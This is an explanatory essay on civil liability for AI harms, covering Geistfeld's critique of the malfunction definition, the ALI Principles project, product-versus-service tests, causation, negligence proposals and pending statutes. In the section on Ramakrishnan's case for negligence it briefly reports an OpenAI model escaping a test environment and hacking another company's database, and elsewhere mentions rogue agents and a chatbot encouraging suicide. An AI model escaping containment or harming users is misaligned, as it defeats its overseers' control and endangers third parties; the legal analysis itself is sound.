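A developer could have to pay for nearly every harm even if no court adopts strict enterprise liability. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), Geistfeld traces this danger to the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction. The Restatement treats a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the manufacturer evidently meant the product to be or do (its "manifest intent"). It defines malfunctions the same way. This definition works well for an airbag, which the manufacturer means to inflate in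 response to particular physical triggers. If the airbag inflates as specified and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned.

Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures are different because developers usually code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer departs from what the developer intended, so it counts as a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable however carefully it designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax. If a chatbot's filter stops 990 of every 1,000 harmful answers, the developer would be strictly liable for harm from the other 10, because it had tried to stop those too. If it had installed no filter, a victim would have to prove that the omission was a design defect.

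The tax may distort developers' choices less than this comparison suggests. If a good filter is cheap, the victim can probably prove that leaving it out was a defect. Once a developer is strictly liable for whatever its filter misses, improving the filter from 990 to 995 would halve that liability. The tax mainly discourages developers from adding protection against a new kind of harm when the law does not yet require it.

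Developers might also avoid the tax by rewriting their specifications. Suppose the filter scores each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the specification is to block anything above 0.8. A harmful answer that scores 0.7 gets through as specified, much like the airbag that inflates correctly but fails to save the passenger. A court might not accept that the specification reflects the developer's real intent. But it would be odd for liability to depend on how engineers worded a specification, which supports Geistfeld's case for a different definition.

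### A warranty based on what consumers expect

Geistfeld would return to section 402A of the Second Restatement. Building on Michael Green's study of its origins, he argues that the section rests on a warranty in tort, under which a product must perform as safely as consumers expect. Unlike an ordinary contract warranty, it can protect victims who did not buy from the seller or who gave notice too late, and the seller cannot disclaim it. Under this warranty, a malfunction is a dangerous failure to perform as consumers expect, whatever the engineers intended. Adequately warned consumers do not expect an AI system's filter to catch everything, so a harmful answer is not automatically a malfunction.

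Geistfeld had already developed the warranty theory in "Strict Products Liability 2.0", where he tried to explain why most courts kept the consumer expectations test. He argued that judges had reasoned by analogy from warranty cases. Many scholars thought instead that the language of strict liability had confused the judges, and Geistfeld argued that they had missed the analogy because their theories were too general or their doctrinal questions too narrow. Keating's Jotwell review explains that a warranty calls for strict liability because buyers cannot tell which cars are lemons or check a factory's quality control, so they need the law to enforce a promise they cannot enforce by shopping carefully. Keating agrees that warranty shaped products liability law, but he thinks some of its strict liabilities come from enterprise liability instead.

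Scholars dispute this history. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) defends George Priest's view that states adopted strict products liability so quickly because leading scholars agreed on enterprise liability. On this account, section 402A grew out of the theory that Geistfeld opposes for AI. Priest also thought its founders had manufacturing defects in mind, an assumption Geistfeld rejects. A court could still adopt the tort warranty because it works better, but the court would have a harder time presenting the change as a return to the section's original meaning.

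Geistfeld's 2017 proposal for driverless cars depends on a definition of this kind. A manufacturer can use fleet data as a defence only if a "fully functioning" operating system caused the crash. If every crash counted as a departure from the manufacturer's manifest intent, no system that caused a crash would be fully functioning, and the defence would never apply. Under the tort warranty, a car that predicts a cyclist's swerve half a second too late may still be performing as an informed buyer would expect.

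But buyers can't learn from a crash rate or insurance premium which failures to expect. They expect the car to stop at red lights, but not because of the premium. Their expectations about a half-second delay are much less settled, and some would expect a computer to react faster than a person.

Bystanders never receive the warning. If courts judge the case by the owner's expectations, the manufacturer can reduce a cyclist's protection by warning the owner. The cyclist could still sue in negligence, but she would face the problems of proof that strict liability was meant to avoid.

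Companies would also have an incentive to warn about everything. If a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" lowered what consumers could expect of every answer, almost nothing would count as a malfunction. Geistfeld requires the warning to be adequate and the danger to be inherent, and a company cannot disclaim the tort warranty. Courts would still have to distinguish a warning from a disclaimer, and "this chatbot sometimes gives the wrong drug dose" could be either. Courts could treat a danger as inherent only if the developer can't remove it at reasonable cost. That would stop developers from substituting warnings for cheap fixes, but victims would again have to argue about alternative designs for software that nobody fully understands.

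## The American Law Institute project and the choice between courts and statutes

Geistfeld's tort warranty helps a victim only if the AI system that hurt her counts as a product, and American courts disagree about whether software does. He is working on that question in his own articles and as reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The project grew out of a conference on AI safety in Palo Alto in the autumn after ChatGPT came out. The research organisations Carnegie and RAND hosted it because they thought AI companies were taking safety too lightly and assuming that nothing would bind them until Congress acted. Geistfeld recalls in his interview with Consumer Finance Monitor that he and a few other tort specialists went to tell the companies that tort law already applied to them. Some people in the industry wanted to know more precisely what it required,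 and he developed the proposal for the project with them and Carnegie.

The American Law Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024. Its announcement, *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), limits the project to bodily injury and property damage because separate Restatement projects cover copyright, defamation and privacy. For now, the project excludes purely financial losses, such as the bank agent's mistaken $90,000 payment, but the Institute may widen it later.

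### Principles, drafts and votes

A Restatement needs decided cases, and there are too few about AI. The Institute therefore chose a Principles text. It usually addresses Principles to legislatures, agencies and private organisations, but can address them to courts when an area of law is new. Geistfeld says the text will read just like a Restatement except for the reporter's notes, which show that the drafters reached the rules by reasoning.

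Geistfeld describes the project's content as "existing law as adapted to the new technology". He doubts that the Institute's members would approve a scheme made from scratch, and he sees no reason for courts to defer to one, since the Institute's expertise lies in drawing conclusions from legal materials. Adapting existing law still leaves the reporters much freedom, because they have to decide which older problem an AI system resembles, and tort scholars who accept the method disagree about that.

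Each draft of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* goes first to about 60 advisers and any Institute members who want to comment, then to the Council, and finally to the whole membership for a vote. According to the project page, the advisers include judges, plaintiffs' lawyers, Catherine Sharkey, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kenneth Abraham and Gregory Keating, who have criticised parts of Geistfeld's work or proposed alternatives to it, are in the members' group. Geistfeld acknowledges that a one-sided text would carry less weight.

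No part of the text appears to have reached a final vote, and the project page still lists only the 2024 decision to begin. The advisers were lukewarm about the reporters' first answer to the product question, and the reporters rewrote it for an American Law Institute meeting on 26 June 2026. The institute then scheduled another for 30 October to discuss a further preliminary draft. Geistfeld's comments on the drafts therefore describe work in progress. In May he said that the opening sections would apply common-law tort principles to AI models and systems and require reasonable care from anyone who distributes, provides or releases one. The reporters have left the liability of users for later.

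### Whether an AI system is a product

In 2023, a federal court in California held that some features of social media platforms were products, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death that the parties later agreed to settle.

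Geistfeld thinks courts have relied on whether a thing is tangible without asking why that mattered. A carmaker's safety decisions are built into the car, so a court can test the brakes without knowing how carefully the engineers worked, but it can judge legal advice only by asking what a careful lawyer would have done. Tangibility was a convenient stand-in for this difference while most products were physical objects.

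Some courts in the social media cases instead treated complaints about the content of information as negligence claims and complaints about its delivery as product claims. An endless feed is a method of delivery, so a user could claim that it was defective. But everything a chatbot produces is information, so a rule that treats all content as a service would exclude most complaints about chatbots from products liability.

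Geistfeld proposed his own solution in an October 2026 article, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). He separates statements of existing fact from content that depends on judgment. A statement of fact is true or false however carefully someone prepared it, and a company that sells such statements implies that they are true. A court can check whether they are true without examining the company's conduct, so the output functions like a product. An AI-written short story carries no such implication and functions like a service. Marketing an AI companion to teenagers, however, implies that talking to it will be reasonably safe.

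Geistfeld's account could change the result in some well-known cases. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a federal appeals court refused to treat *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a product after readers became severely ill, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. On Geistfeld's account, a statement that a mushroom is edible is much like a chart, whether it appears in a book or in a chatbot's answer.

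The distinction is harder to apply to a whole conversation. Suppose a chatbot wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible, then tells the sick user that she can wait until morning to call a doctor. The identification is a factual claim, but the advice to wait is a judgment, so two legal rules could govern one injury. For every output of a general-purpose model, Geistfeld holds the distributor to expert knowledge and extends liability along the chain of distribution, which reduces the practical difference between the rules. But a jury would still have to decide which statement caused the harm.

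Sharkey would ask instead whether the company mass-produces the system and exposes many people to the same risk. She compares ChatGPT to off-the-shelf software, which the Third Restatement treats as more like a good than custom software is. She sees an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents as more like a service. She and Geistfeld would both abandon tangibility as the test, but they could classify the same system differently. A mass-market story generator looks like a product under her test and a service under his. If the law firm's agent invents a court decision, it looks like a product under his test and a service under hers.

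### Which company owes which duty

An AI product often has several makers. For example, a lab might train a foundation model, a medical software company might fine-tune it on scans, and a hospital might use the result to look for tumours. Geistfeld calls these layers the system stack, and would give each party duties over the safety decisions it controls. Only the lab can choose the data for the original training. The software company is responsible for the scans it adds, and the hospital is best placed to notice if the system keeps missing tumours in some patients. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, it may also have to monitor use.

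Who should be liable is less clear when a failure has causes in more than one layer. The original model might have a weakness that does no harm until the software company fine-tunes the model, and each company could then blame the other. Sharkey points to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added. She reasons that an image generator's developer might likewise have to build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model to make abusive images. The analogy is imperfect because the Court limited the duty to products that required the dangerous part, and an image generator does not require abusive fine-tuning.

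These duties cover only the general kinds of risk that a company can foresee. For example, a developer can foresee that somebody will ask its chatbot how to build a bioweapon, so Geistfeld thinks the developer should install a filter.

Developers have not relied much on unpredictability in court. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan reports finding no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants he found said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a jury would react badly to the unpredictability argument, because releasing a system whose dangerous behaviour nobody can control may itself be negligent. However, there have been only a few of these cases, and most never reached a jury.

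### When nobody can say which injuries the AI caused

Geistfeld expects causation to be among the hardest and most contentious parts of the project. When he spoke in May, the project had not yet examined it in depth. AI models behave probabilistically, so he compares them to drugs and toxic chemicals. Researchers may know that a drug harms 3% of the people who take it without knowing why it harms those people and not others.

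Suppose that 10,000 people with the same symptom ask a carelessly designed chatbot for advice, and 130 of them die. Without the chatbot, 100 would have died. The chatbot caused 30 deaths, but nobody can tell which. The chance that it caused any one of the 130 deaths is 30 in 130, or 23%. Tort law ordinarily requires more than 50%, so all 130 families would lose. The developer would pay nothing unless the chatbot more than doubled the number of deaths.

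Geistfeld argues that if victims can never prove causation, the developer in effect owes them no duty. They would have a right without a remedy, which he says is a problem under several state constitutions. But he does not want to excuse plaintiffs from proof whenever proof is difficult. Some courts have compromised in medical cases by awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance of survival. If damages for a death were $1 million, each family in the example would receive about $231,000. The developer would pay $30 million in total, matching the harm it caused, although 100 of the families would receive money for deaths it did not cause.

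A plaintiff in a negligence case must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, she has to show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks this will often be impossible because the models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This inference would help with the skipped test, but much less with the 130 deaths, since most of them would have happened anyway.

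### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main source of liability for foundation models. Products liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and he identifies several ways a model could hurt people without a sale. A thief could steal it, a developer could release it free for anyone to download, or a company could use it only internally. He cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Negligence applies to all of these cases because it covers risky conduct in general.

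He also thinks products liability would direct juries to the wrong evidence. Under a typical instruction, jurors compare the product's design with a safer one. But developers discover much of a model's behaviour through training rather than choosing it, and the real complaint may be that they tested too little or that employees ignored signs of misuse. An instruction about reasonable care covers those failures directly. Products liability also gives special weight to what consumers want, but a model that helps its user attack someone may be doing what that consumer wanted.

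A customer defrauded by a carelessly designed AI sales agent may also have no negligence claim, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would let courts base negligence duties on criminal law and intentional torts, so that a developer would have to take care not to release an agent that commits fraud.

Ramakrishnan would also help victims prove negligence. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, he would let a jury find the developer negligent from that behaviour alone, without expert testimony about testing. Geistfeld's tort warranty would instead make the company strictly liable for a malfunction. Under Ramakrishnan's main version, the jury may infer negligence but does not have to, and the developer can respond with evidence of its care. One of his possible definitions of a malfunction is behaviour that goes against the developer's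 own specific intentions. That resembles the definition Geistfeld blames for the perfection tax, but the tax would be milder here because a careful developer could still win.

Both reporters resist general strict liability, partly because it could discourage useful AI, and both think courts can often judge a model without understanding its inner workings. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict products liability for egregious behaviour, but he is more doubtful than Geistfeld that it is worth stretching product law to allow this.

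### Whether lawsuits reveal risks or discourage research

Sharkey's strongest argument for products liability is that lawsuits bring out information. The Food and Drug Administration can't monitor all 11,000 drugs on the American market by itself, and lawsuits push manufacturers to keep studying side effects after a drug goes on sale. She thinks products liability could do the same for AI while regulators learn enough to write rules.

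Ramakrishnan fears the opposite effect. A company that investigates its model may find evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, and evidence that it knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) describes the same problem with incident reports, because an engineer's account of what went wrong helps fix the system but also helps prove that it was defective.

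Sharkey's drug example may support both of them. Drug companies run trials because the FDA requires them, and they must also update their labels under federal law. Lawsuits add to that information. AI has no comparable regulator, so a company can avoid creating much of the evidence. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that independent experts or officials must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

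### Courts that move slowly and statutes that may age quickly

Geistfeld expects the full project to take "easily a decade". He hopes to influence the law sooner because courts sometimes cite the Institute's preliminary drafts, and the reporters are choosing the order of topics with that in mind. Even so, a court can rule only on the case in front of it, and courts in different states can reach different answers.

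A legislature can settle a question for everyone at once, but it may do so too early. Geistfeld cites the EU's AI Act, whose drafters, he says, had driverless cars and similar systems in mind and had to rework the framework when generative AI arrived. He would rather have regulation and tort law serve different purposes, and sees California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as good examples of this approach. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

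These disclosures could help courts decide what reasonable care requires. If four labs report running a certain test before releasing a model and a fifth does not run it, a person hurt by the fifth lab's model can ask why. Geistfeld hopes this will lead labs to compete to improve safety. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and penalise a developer for a catastrophe if the developer skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Such a rule would encourage developers to copy good practice, but it could make them reluctant to report new precautions they might not keep up.

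The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states published in July 2026, would establish by statute that frontier models are products and their developers are manufacturers. It treats every harmful output as the product of the model. Geistfeld's distinction between facts and judgments would no longer matter for those models. The bill covers only models that work across at least two kinds of task and could cause serious harm without human control, so it would not cover a system that only drives cars.

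The bill also departs from Geistfeld's approach to the system stack. If a defective model causes harm, each developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause can be liable for the whole loss. Suppose a court awards a victim $10 million and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to a company that deployed the model. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer pays the full amount. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability. These rules protect the victim but weaken the link between what a company controls and what it pays.

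Some of the bill's other provisions address Ramakrishnan's concerns. Courts would have to consider testing, security and monitoring when deciding whether a model is defective, which makes the developer's conduct part of the product claim. Developers would have to keep test results and incident records for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Complying with regulations would not by itself defeat a claim. Geistfeld's 2017 plan for driverless cars, by contrast, would let a manufacturer satisfy its tort duties by meeting federal rules.

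The EU has already legislated through its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable without fault for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Victims must still prove a defect and causation, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

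Even this directive does not fully avoid Geistfeld's problem, because its recitals state that information is not a product. If a chatbot recommends a fatal drug dose, the plaintiff will argue that the software was defective, and the company may argue that the complaint is about information. Geistfeld notes that European lawyers are struggling with the same question.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states keep stronger protections. The proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combines federal preemption with a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Senate Panel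 Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models or when agents go rogue. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) also calls for changes to the law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
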